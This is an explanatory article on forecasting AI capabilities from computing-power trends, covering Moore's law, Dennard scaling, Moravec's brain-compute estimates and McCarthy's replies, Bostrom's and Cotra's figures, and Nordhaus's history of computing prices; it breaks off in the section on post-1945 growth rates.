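# Forecasting AI capabilities from long-run trends in computing power

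## How a hardware trend is turned into a date for a capability

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) from hardware trends means using the growth rate of computing power to predict when machines will be able to do a given thing, such as match a person at most intellectual work. These forecasts rely on an unusually persistent trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised the period to two years. People call this regularity "Moore's law", and also use the name loosely for the growth of computing power in general.

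Every forecast of this kind takes the same three steps. The forecaster measures how fast computing power is growing, assumes how much of it the capability needs, and solves for the date at which the trend reaches that amount. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the inputs and working out what the resulting date refers to.

### Units

Compute is the amount of computation that someone uses or has available, measured either as a total number of operations or as operations per second. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, likens the total to a distance, which takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle. The usual unit today is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. Older forecasts use MIPS, or million instructions per second.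 The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the brain's equivalent at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

These units are rough. Anders Sandberg complained in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the chip's design. Moravec answered that the benchmark suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two, which is less than one doubling and so shifts a forecast by a year or two at most. Specialised hardware is a worse problem. By Moravec's count, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when processing chess moves and about 1,000 MIPS on anything else.

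### The formula

Call the assumed amount the compute requirement, and the time the trend takes to double the doubling time. Then:

*years to wait = doubling time × log₂(compute requirement ÷ present level)*

The logarithm to base 2 is just the number of doublings between here and there. Suppose that today's machines do 10¹² operations per second:

| Compute requirement | Doublings needed | Wait, doubling every year | Wait, doubling every two years |
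|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations per second | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 10¹⁷ operations per second | 16.6 | 16.6 years | 33.2 years |

These invented numbers are close to a real case. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months. To estimate the computing power required, he used an anchor, a known quantity that stands in for the unknown one. His anchor, as in most such forecasts, was the human brain. His low figure was Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second. Moravec had compared the retina with robot vision programs that do a similar job, which gave 1,000 MIPS, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times larger than the retina. For the high figure, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons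 by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded to 10¹⁷. The thousandfold gap between the two figures comes largely from whether a program is assumed to need to imitate every neuron or only the overall behaviour of clumps of a thousand.

With those inputs, the formula gives about the start of 2004 or 2007 for the low requirement and about the start of 2014 or 2022 for the high one. Bostrom's printed dates are 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024, so he rounded up by as much as two years. More oddly, he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after 2012, yet both of his dates for the high requirement are later than that.

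### What an error costs

A tenfold error in the estimated computing requirement moves the forecast date by about 3.3 doubling times (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32), however distant the target is. If computing power doubles every two years, the date moves by about 6.6 years. Bostrom made the same point in a note, where he estimated that raising his upper estimate tenfold would add only three to five years. The method is attractive largely because an error of this size hardly seems to matter on an exponential trend, and nobody knows the brain's operations per second to within a factor of ten.

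A tenfold error in the compute estimate matters even less on a faster trend. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, put the doubling time of the compute used to train leading language models at 5.2 months in its November 2026 edition. At that rate, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by about 17 months.

Errors in the doubling time matter more, because they change the whole wait in proportion. In the last cell of the table, the target is five orders of magnitude away, so a doubling time that is wrong by a fifth (2.4 years instead of 2) shifts the date by 6.6 years, as much as a tenfold error in the requirement. In general, for a target *n* orders of magnitude away, an error of one part in *n* in the doubling time has the same effect as a tenfold error in the requirement. Long-range forecasts therefore depend mostly on the assumed growth rate, which has changed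 over time. Moravec reported doublings every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

The formula also omits algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute. These methods lower the requirement while hardware improves. If hardware doubles every *D* years and the requirement halves every *H* years, the two rates add, and the wait becomes log₂(requirement ÷ present level) ÷ (1/*D* + 1/*H*). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the operations needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. If hardware doubles every two years, that rate would cut the 13.3-year wait in the table to 5.3 years. Forecasters often combine both effects into one number,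 effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The gain from methods is much harder to measure than physical compute, and an *H* measured on one task may not hold for a capability that nobody has yet produced.

### Whose computer?

"The present level" in the formula can refer to at least three quantities, and forecasts often slide from one to another.

A forecast can use three measures of computing power: price-performance, the computing power available to the largest single project, and the world's total stock of computing hardware. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware provides. What the largest project can afford grows with both price-performance and budgets, while the world stock limits how many copies of a system could run at once. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips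 has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, whereas the computing power used in the largest language-model training runs doubles every 5.2 months. Increased spending explains most of the difference. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes the larger part of the growth in training compute to it. For the world stock, the closest figure on Epoch AI's dashboard is the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which doubles every nine months. The stock itself is the sum of past sales minus retired hardware, and it would settle into the same growth rate only if sales kept growing steadily for years.

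So a tenfold error in the estimate of the computing power required shifts the forecast date by 5.6 years for someone with a fixed budget and by 17 months for the biggest spender, as long as each trend lasts.

The choice of machine can affect the forecast date more than anything else. Moravec's 1998 article derives two dates from one requirement of 100 million MIPS. The best supercomputers of the day, at a few million MIPS, were within a factor of a hundred of that figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he saw no reason for anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, so he cared about when a $1,000 computer would reach it, which he put in the 2020s.

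In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in 1974 he thought 10¹² operations per second would be enough, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble them in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the late 1990s he wanted 10¹⁴ operations per second in a $1,000 personal computer, and expected them by about 2030. The requirement had risen a hundredfold, which added 6.6 doublings, and the budget had shrunk by a factor of a few million, which added more than 20. Most of the added doublings therefore came from the smaller budget rather than the higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

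Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the 1998 exchange, asked Moravec why, if progress follows the typical researcher's computer, we shouldn't fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. In reply, Moravec assumed that a workstation costs $100,000 a year and does 100 MIPS in year 1, that the price of computing halves annually, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with a workstation each would then have enough computing power in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million supercomputers would have it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model still lacked its key part, a function relating successful trials to both machines and people. His objection seems right, since the formula gives a date for the hardware without accounting for the labour.

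### Running a system and training it

Running compute is the rate, in operations per second, needed to use a finished system. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it. The brain estimates above are running figures. To convert one into a training figure, the forecaster has to multiply it by the time spent learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second and learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²³ operations in total. Heim lists this kind of lifetime total among the milestones that forecasters use.

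Training a human-level system by machine learning may take vastly more computation than running it for a lifetime. *Moore's Law*, a page from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who drafted a report on AI timelines in 2020, that such a system would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run and somewhere around 10³³ FLOP to train. A machine just fast enough to run the system would need roughly three billion years to train it. Finishing in one year would take three billion such machines, which is more than 31 doublings of computing power. A developer would have to make up that difference with a larger budget, better hardware or better methods, so a forecast based only on when hardware can run the system can be decades too early. Moravec recognized the distinction in 1998 and expected factories to train robots on big computers before copying the results into cheap ones, but he had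 in mind a ratio of about a thousand.

The figure for training compute conventionally covers only the final training run, though Heim notes that developers usually make dozens to hundreds of runs before it. It also excludes the compute used to run the trained model. A single use takes little compute compared with training, but the total across all users probably exceeds that of training.

### Does the capability follow the compute?

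The formula gives a date for hardware. Getting a date for a capability requires a further claim. The weak form of this claim is that nobody will achieve the capability until enough compute is available. The strong form is that the capability follows soon after the compute arrives, because people find the methods once they have machines to try them on.

Even the weak form has had opponents. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought the field lacked ideas. He wrote in *What is artificial intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

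In the weak form, some amount of computing power is necessary for a capability, but the anchors that forecasters use show only what amount would be sufficient. If the brain does 10¹⁴ operations per second, then 10¹⁴ is enough, given the right program, but less might also be enough. The Astral Codex Ten text attributes a sharp version of this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that a machine of equal ability must also draw 20 watts, and he sees no more reason to assume that it must match the brain's operations. A brain anchor therefore can't supply a strict earliest date, because a more efficient method might arrive first. Someone like Moravec could reply that the anchor still gives the right region to look in, which is a reasonable aim for an estimate, though it doesn't establish a minimum.

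In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". His evidence came mainly from computer vision, where tracking a white line took about 1 MIPS, following complex grey patches took 10, and following a road took 100. Speech and handwriting recognition were on a similar path. Hanson objected that many researchers had avoided these fields precisely because they looked limited by processor speed. In other fields, he argued, the bottleneck might be how much a program knew, and then there would be no reason for ability to track hardware. Moravec conceded that suddenly giving a few researchers huge computers would expose other bottlenecks, but maintained that computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time.

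The claim has become more popular since. In *Reflections on 2025* (December 2025), Albanie called his version the "Compute Theory of Everything" and treated Moravec's old thesis as a guide to the next few years. A more sober Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues, including Albanie, names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the three drivers of past progress. It cites a study by Grace of six areas, including chess and factoring, in which better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, or a third to a half of the combined gain. These figures suggest that hardware did not produce all the gains directly, but they are compatible with faster hardware being what lets people find the better algorithms. The strong form of the claim depends on this indirect effect.

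The two forms also fail in different ways. If a capability appears with far less compute than the forecaster said it required, the requirement was wrong. If the compute becomes available but the capability doesn't appear, that counts against the strong form but not the weak one. Heim draws the natural conclusion that, in that case, the missing pieces are algorithmic.

### Projecting backward

The same reasoning also applies to the past. A forecaster can compare an estimate of the compute a task requires with the machines of an earlier decade, and ask whether lack of compute explains why people failed at the task then.

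According to Albanie, Moravec called the years from roughly 1960 to 1990 "the big freeze" in his own field, AI, when researchers had about 1 MIPS each. Hardware improved throughout, but the gains went into cheaper machines for more people. If following a road takes 100 MIPS, no laboratory with 1 MIPS could have done it at driving speed, however good its ideas. McCarthy instead attributed the slow progress of those decades to a shortage of theory.

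Deciding which machine to count is again a problem, because a list of the most powerful machines that existed can badly overstate what anyone could do with them. Hanson pointed out that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, large parallel computers, before 1990. Moravec replied that he had spent a 1992 sabbatical trying to fit a robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the workstation on his desk did 20.

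Backward projection also conflates whether an old machine could have run the finished program with whether people at the time could have found the program using the machines they had. Finding it takes training and many failed attempts, which may use far more compute than running the result. McCarthy could therefore be right that the old computers were fast enough to run an intelligent program, and Moravec could also be right that nobody had one because computers were slow.

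Experiments can partly address this by revisiting an old problem and changing one ingredient. Shah and colleagues describe one by Andrej Karpathy, who in 2022 rebuilt a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits, added techniques that researchers had developed since then, and cut its error rate by 60 percent. The 1989 network was therefore limited partly by its methods. The experiment can't show how much computing the field needed to discover the newer techniques.

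## 1965 to 1988: from Moore's law to the first dates for human-level computing power

Moore's law started as a forecast about the cheapest way to build electronic circuits. About ten years later, Hans Moravec used a related trend, the falling price of transistors, and an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when hardware would reach human level. His date was badly wrong, though the price trend held up rather well.

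### Moore's line

In 1965 Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, single pieces of silicon that carry several transistors and other components. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on each circuit. For simple circuits, doubling the number nearly halves the cost per component, because the silicon and the package cost about the same. But circuits with more components are more likely to be defective, and past a certain number the losses outweigh the savings. The number that minimizes the cost per component therefore depends on the manufacturing technology of the time. Moore put it at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much.

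According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the law's origins, Moore drew a line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964. The number of components had roughly doubled every year, starting from a single transistor. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that he "just extrapolated this line another decade". Sixteen doublings from one component in 1959 give 65,536 in 1975, and his printed forecast was 65,000. The fit was loose. The same line gives 64 components in 1965 and 2,048 in 1970, while he estimated that the cost per component would be lowest at 50 and about 1,000 components in those years.

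Moore called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" and checked for physical obstacles. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows a quarter of a million per square inch. A circuit of 65,000 would therefore need about a quarter of a square inch, and silicon wafers were already an inch or more across. Raising the share of working chips would take engineering but no new science. Heat looked manageable too, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component.

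Ten years later the yearly doubling had approximately held. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, now plotted the most complex chips rather than those with the cheapest components, so the comparison isn't exact. He then split the growth since 1959 by cause:

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5 |
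| Cleverer devices and circuits | about 100 | 6.7 |

The biggest contribution came from cleverness in design, which gave more of the chip's surface to components and less to the wiring and isolation between them. Moore thought this source was nearly used up because the latest memory chips packed their components almost as tightly as possible. He expected at most another factor of four from it. Chip area and line width could keep improving as before. Together they had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months, and Moore suggested that the overall rate might fall to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

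This revision makes a large difference to extrapolations. Doubling every year for ten years multiplies the number of components by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Mollick (2006) finds it odd that people later called Moore's law "the only stable ruler" for companies, given that Moore changed it after ten years. But Moore foresaw the slowdown, which the curve itself showed no sign of, because he had looked at what was driving the growth.

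### Why smaller transistors were also faster

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, but forecasting computing power requires an estimate of operations per second. Dennard scaling links the two. A group at IBM, formed in 1970 to work out how to shrink transistors from about 5 micrometres to about 1, found this rule, and Dennard (1981) later described how they did it.

In the transistors they studied, a voltage on a gate controls whether current can flow between two regions called the source and the drain. A depletion region, which contains almost no mobile charge, surrounds each of them. When designers moved the source and drain closer together than about 4 micrometres, the two depletion regions began to merge, and the gate lost control of the current. Dennard's group found that they could shrink the depletion regions by a factor of *a* if they lowered the voltage and raised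 the concentration of impurities in the silicon by the same factor. They could then shrink every dimension of the transistor by *a* without changing the pattern of the electric field inside it.

If *a* = 2, each transistor covers a quarter of the area, so four fit where one did. Each also switches about twice as fast, because the charges cross half the distance in a field of the same strength. Each runs at half the voltage and half the current, so it uses a quarter of the power. The four transistors together therefore give off as much heat as the old one did, and the chip needs no extra cooling.

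Halving the dimensions of transistors fits four times as many on the same area of silicon and makes each twice as fast, so together they can switch eight times as often. In general, shrinking the dimensions by a factor of *a* gives a gain of *a*³, so going from 5 micrometres to 1 would ideally give a factor of 125. As long as a square inch of chip costs about the same to make, computing power per dollar can grow faster than the number of components.

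Dennard's group presented the idea in 1972 and published the full paper in 1974. Thomas Stanley had already written a report on the same principles in 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, a page on the history of scaling. The rule depends on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrink, which chip makers managed until the mid-2000s.

### Moravec's two routes to a million

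In 1976 Moravec was still McCarthy's student, trying to make a robot vehicle steer by television camera. His computer was the KA-10 model of the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories. Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that the PDP-10 was about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system. He reached this number in two ways.

Moravec's first estimate starts from vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a million-point image renewed ten times a second. Near the retina, a thin layer of neurons applies one simple operation, such as picking out edges, to the whole image. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as that layer, and Moravec assumed that each equally thin slice of it does as much computation. That makes 1,000 operations per image, or 10,000 per second. A carefully written PDP-10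 program took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point image, so matching the visual system would take 1.6 million PDP-10s (10,000 × 160). He then conceded that a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every image, and lowered the figure to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

For the second route he defined a measure of computing that applies to any device. If a system can move to any of *N* equally likely next states in a time *t*, then

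*compute power = log₂(N) ÷ t*

in bits per second. A completely predictable device scores zero, because *N* is 1. In one microsecond the PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions lead to the same result whatever their order, however, and subtracting these brought the figure down to 8.5 million. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once per millisecond. That comes to 40 trillion bits per second. The ratio is nearly five million, which Moravec rounded to "about a million".

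The two results agree to within a factor of ten or so, but the comparison isn't quite fair, so the agreement is not reassuring. For the brain, Moravec counted every neuron as a separate switch and did not deduct for redundant combinations. For the computer, he counted whole instructions, each of which uses many switches, and did deduct for redundancy. He noted that a processor built from 100,000 devices, each switching every 100 nanoseconds, could reach 10¹² bits per second if someone rewired it for each task. By that count, the brain's rate is only 40 times higher.

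Most of the millionfold gap therefore comes from using a general-purpose machine that people can reprogram easily. Moravec accepted this because rewiring a computer for every experiment would take far too much of the designer's time. He added that if custom chips became cheap and quick to design, his numbers might turn out too pessimistic. Making programming more convenient widened the gap. When several users shared the PDP-10 and ran their programs through an interpreter, which translates each instruction as it goes, he thought each might get only 10,000 bits per second, one four-billionth of the brain's rate.

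His colleagues, as Moravec remembered it in 2004, considered even the millionfold gap horribly pessimistic.

### The price forecast

Moravec collected transistor prices to find out when the gap would close. A transistor cost $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965, and by 1976 the transistors in a cheap calculator cost a twentieth of a cent each. Counting gains in speed and reliability, he read this as a steady tenfold fall in cost every five years. That is the same rate as Moore's 1965 forecast of component costs, and it means a dollar buys twice as much every 18 months.

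Moravec then predicted that prices would fall a hundredfold over the next five years, faster than his own trend, and the usual tenfold in the five years after that. He argued that prices drop faster when a product reaches a mass market, as transistor radios had in the early 1960s, and that processors were about to go into washing machines and cars. But none of the prices marked in his table fell a hundredfold in five years. The closest was the price of a pocket calculator, which fell from $200 in 1970 to $5 in 1976, a factor of 40 in six years.

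Moravec took his starting price from the LSI-11, a small processor board that sold for under $500 in large quantities. Another $500 would buy more memory, making a $1,000 machine that he judged "somewhat less powerful than the KA-10". By his estimate, a million of these machines would match a human being, at a cost of $1 billion in 1976. After a thousandfold fall in price, the same power would cost $1 million in 1986. He expected the 1986 version to use fewer, faster processors, and he designed a network that would let a very large number of processors exchange messages without costing more than the processors themselves.

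### How far off was it?

The forecast amounts to a PDP-10 for one dollar in 1986. In 1998 Moravec listed what AI researchers had paid for 1 MIPS, which is slightly more computing power than a PDP-10 provided. The price was $100,000 in the early 1980s (in a Vax computer), about $10,000 by the middle of the decade (in a Sun-3 workstation), and $1,000 in 1990 (in a low-end personal computer). So around 1986 a million dollars bought roughly a hundred PDP-10s' worth of computing power, while the forecast had predicted a million.

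Part of this error was already in Moravec's starting price of $1,000 per PDP-10. He wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the KA-10 and sold for around $10 million. That is $100,000 for the speed of one PDP-10, the same as the Vax a few years later and a hundred times his starting price. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because $1,000 was a bulk price for bare boards and the other prices are for complete computers. But if $1,000 had bought something close to a usable PDP-10 in 1976, it's difficult to see why research groups kept paying $100,000.

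The rest of the error lies in the growth rate:

| | Forecast of 1976 | Moravec's other figures | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a PDP-10's speed in 1976 | $1,000 | about $100,000 | 100 |
| Fall in price over ten years | 1,000-fold | about 10-fold | 100 |
| Price in the mid-1980s | $1 | about $10,000 | 10,000 |

These are round numbers for different kinds of machine, so only the orders of magnitude mean much. If he had kept to the steady rate in his own table, a hundredfold fall per decade, the error in growth would have been a factor of 10 instead of 100.

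Moravec reported that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second. That is about 60 cents per million operations per second. If one such operation counts as one instruction, which favors the cluster, the forecast of a one-dollar PDP-10 came true about 18 years late.

If Moravec had started from $100,000 and changed nothing else, he would have needed two more tenfold price falls at five years each, which would have moved his date from 1986 to 1996. If he had also replaced the expected hundredfold fall with his table's steady rate, he would have needed five tenfold falls over 25 years, which gives 2001. The starting price therefore accounts for ten years of the delay and the expected price collapse for five. Only the remaining three years come from error in the long-run trend itself, which is a good result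 for a line based on transistor prices up to 1976. The present level matters exactly as much as the requirement in the formula, and here the starting price, which anyone could have checked against a price list, caused more of the delay than the extrapolation did.

### Why he wanted the power first

Moravec thought that lack of computing power was distorting AI research, and his favourite comparison was with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people who tried it with weak engines found it "heartbreakingly difficult". With a powerful enough engine, even a badly shaped aircraft gets off the ground, and its builders can then use test flights to improve the shape. He expected that AI researchers with plenty of computing power could likewise try crude methods, compare the results and refine whatever worked. The lack of it forced them to look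 for efficient methods from the start, with no evidence that any existed.

He also expected the gains to compound. Faster machines would run better compilers (programs that turn readable code into machine instructions) and better systems for symbolic mathematics, which would help people build the next round of tools. The early results would be "inefficient kludges", but they would arrive sooner than an elegant theory because machines would have done more of the work.

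Moravec drew some confidence from biology that the target was not too hard. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and good eyes separately from vertebrates. Birds solve some learning problems better than most mammals, using different parts of the brain. He reasoned that if evolution had reached clever behaviour several times by blind search, engineers ought to be able to reach it too.

Moravec blamed wishful thinking, fear for funding and some snobbery for the fact that so few colleagues agreed with him. Influential people in the field wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, so that researchers would discover laws first and build machines afterwards. Moravec asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

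Moravec wrote in 1976 that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the beginnings of AI, yet the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". A sceptic could take that as evidence that computing power wasn't the obstacle. Moravec's only answer at the time was that the remaining gap was enormous. He gave a better answer in the 1990s, when he pointed to the "big freeze" in computing power per researcher.

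### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy responded in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a computer file dated 29 May 1976, 17 days after the essay. He doubted that more computing power was either sufficient or necessary for human-level intelligence. He wrote that the AI ideas of the time were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also wrote that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he added that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase".

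These statements are consistent. McCarthy denied that the extra power was either sufficient or necessary, but allowed that it might be the quickest way. If the quickest way requires a millionfold increase, a forecaster can reasonably use the date of that increase as a guess at the earliest likely arrival. On McCarthy's view, the real arrival could still come much later, because the power alone is not enough, or sooner, if someone has a very good idea.

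McCarthy's most telling objection was to Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely too slow to run. He called this "simply false" and proposed a test using numbers from Moravec's essay. At 160 seconds each, the thousand operations needed to process one image completely would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 was five times as fast and would finish the job in about nine hours. Anyone who had a brute-force solution to vision could therefore demonstrate it on a single picture by running the machine overnight.

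Nobody had such a program, so McCarthy was right about the claim as Moravec had written it. But his objection doesn't refute the case for more computing power. A researcher who needs two days for each trial can run fewer than 200 a year, even with a shared machine entirely to himself. In the 1978 revision, Moravec described this problem in his own work. His vehicle program needed several minutes for each frame, and he could often judge a change only after tens of frames, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a single test would have taken days or weeks. On this account, the lack of computing power was delaying the search for a method. That is easier to defend than the claim that the method already existed, though Moravec kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions in the revised text.

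McCarthy also questioned using animals as a guide, because animal brains evolved and, he wrote, "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". A designer might find a kind of mind that evolution could never have reached, and that mind might need far less computation than the brain.

### From a million dollars to a personal computer

After McCarthy's comments, Moravec (1977) still predicted that the gap would close in ten years in *Intelligent Machines*, a longer text that combined the two earlier essays. He repeated the forecast in the 1978 revision. Because the forecast stayed at ten years, the predicted date had moved two years later in two years.

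In 2004, Moravec remembered a budget of a few billion dollars from his 1974 draft. His published 1976 essay has the same ten-year timescale but a budget of only a million dollars. Perhaps he assumed something close to current prices in the draft, since a million machines at $1,000 each would cost a billion dollars, and in the essay he counted on prices falling. He may also have misremembered the details after thirty years.

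The difference greatly affects how accurate the forecast looks. At the mid-1980s price of $10,000 per MIPS, a million MIPS would have cost $10 billion. A forecast of a few billion dollars would have been off by a factor of a few, while the printed forecast was off by a factor of ten thousand.

By the end of the 1970s Moravec had given up on an Apollo programme for AI. He thought instead that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could build one supercomputer with the necessary power in about 20 years. If he remembered this correctly, it was his best forecast of the period, because the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 exceeded the trillion operations per second he had thought necessary. But by the mid-1980s he doubted that anyone would give even one supercomputer to AI. He began to ask when ordinary researchers could afford the hardware, and published his answer in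 his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

For the book, he replaced the count of switching events with an early version of his retina comparison. He estimated that matching the retina took a billion operations per second. *The Universal Robot*, an essay that repeats the estimate, equates this with the power of a Cray 2, then one of the fastest supercomputers in the world. To scale up to the whole brain, he multiplied by 10,000 to account for its larger number of neurons, which gave 10¹³ operations per second, or ten thousand Crays.

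Comparing one function with another avoids the 1976 essay's mismatched comparison of neurons with instructions. The weak step is now the factor of 10,000, which assumes that a neuron elsewhere in the brain does about as much useful work as one in the retina. The estimate also depends on whether the scaling uses neuron count or volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. When Moravec scaled by volume ten years later, his estimate rose tenfold.

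From the historical fall in the cost of computing, he concluded that a $10,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. The formula gives nearly the same range. In the mid-1980s, $10,000 bought about 1 MIPS, so reaching 10¹³ operations per second, or 10 million MIPS, would take 23.3 doublings. That takes 35 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, which gives 2020, while doubling every two years gives about 2031. Compared with the 1976 forecast, he now required ten times the power at a hundredth of the price. If the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years, that change explains only 15 of the 34 to 44 years added to the forecast date. The rest comes mainly from starting with what computers actually cost and no longer assuming a sudden collapse in price.

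## 1990 to 2008: curves drawn back to 1900 and forward to the 2040s

Moravec took the growth rate for his 1988 forecast from the historical fall in the cost of computing. Over the next twenty years, that history became the main evidence for forecasts of this kind. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend back to 1900, more than half a century before the first integrated circuit, and forward into the 2020s and 2040s. The economist William Nordhaus reconstructed the history from original records. The three broadly agree that computing became cheaper very fast after the Second World War, but they disagree about the decades before it. The later dates in Kurzweil's forecasts depend partly on who is right about those decades.

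### Pricing a calculation before there were chips

Adding machines have no transistors, so a historian who wants to put them on the same chart as personal computers has to compare price-performance. This requires choosing which machines to include, converting their speeds to one unit and correcting their prices for inflation.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives the most careful of these long-run curves. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1, assuming that the person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80. At that speed a million standard calculations take 278 hours, which he priced at about $460 in 2006 dollars. He then found prices and speeds for 253 devices, mostly ordinary machines. The choice of machines matters, because an IBM supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as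 much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

Almost all commercial machines before the war could only add, so he measured their speed by addition time. The evidence is patchy. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that its machine took a minute and a half to add a column that took a clerk nine minutes. In Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan, averaging 75 seconds per addition task against 120. That result would make the abacus about four and a half times as fast as pencil and paper, but Japanese licensing exams suggest that a user with the lowest licence was only about 10 percent faster than pencil and paper.

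For electronic computers Nordhaus drew on two formulas. Moravec's formula divides the information in an average operation by the time it takes:

*power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)*

The word length is the number of binary digits that the machine handles at once, and the weights assume seven additions for every multiplication. The formula mainly measures speed, because halving the times doubles the result, while doubling the memory adds only one bit to the top line. The second formula comes from Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who also counted the time spent on input and output. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, reports that Knight based his weights on real workloads, including 100 scientific problems. For recent machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks that time whole programs. The VAX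 11-780, conventionally rated at 1 MIPS, has a calculated speed of about 150 million times that of pencil and paper.

Early users mostly rented their computers, so the price has to be per unit of time. Knight's data record how many seconds a dollar bought on each machine, as The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) explains. For purchased machines, Nordhaus counted 10 percent of the price per year for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, and divided the total by 2,000 working hours. A $1,000 computer therefore costs 10 cents an hour, plus running costs. Dividing by a general price index then removes inflation.

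So many conversions could add up to a large error over a trillionfold range. To check, Nordhaus had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Timed directly, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion he had calculated through his chain of benchmarks. The benchmarks agree much less well over short periods. Two of them, applied to the same 30 personal computers over eleven months, showed annual improvements of 24 and 38 percent.

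The choice of price index makes an even bigger difference. In US government statistics, the real price of computers fell by about 20 percent a year between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell by about 50 percent a year. Part of the gap arises because a computer contains much besides its processor. In late 2005, the processor in an $809 Dell cost $218. The amount a dollar buys doubles about every three and a half years on the official figures and about every 17 months on Nordhaus's. A forecaster who used the official rate would therefore expect any target to take two and a half times as long to reach.

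### A break in 1944

Nordhaus estimated a separate growth rate for each decade after 1945. His rates are logarithmic, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

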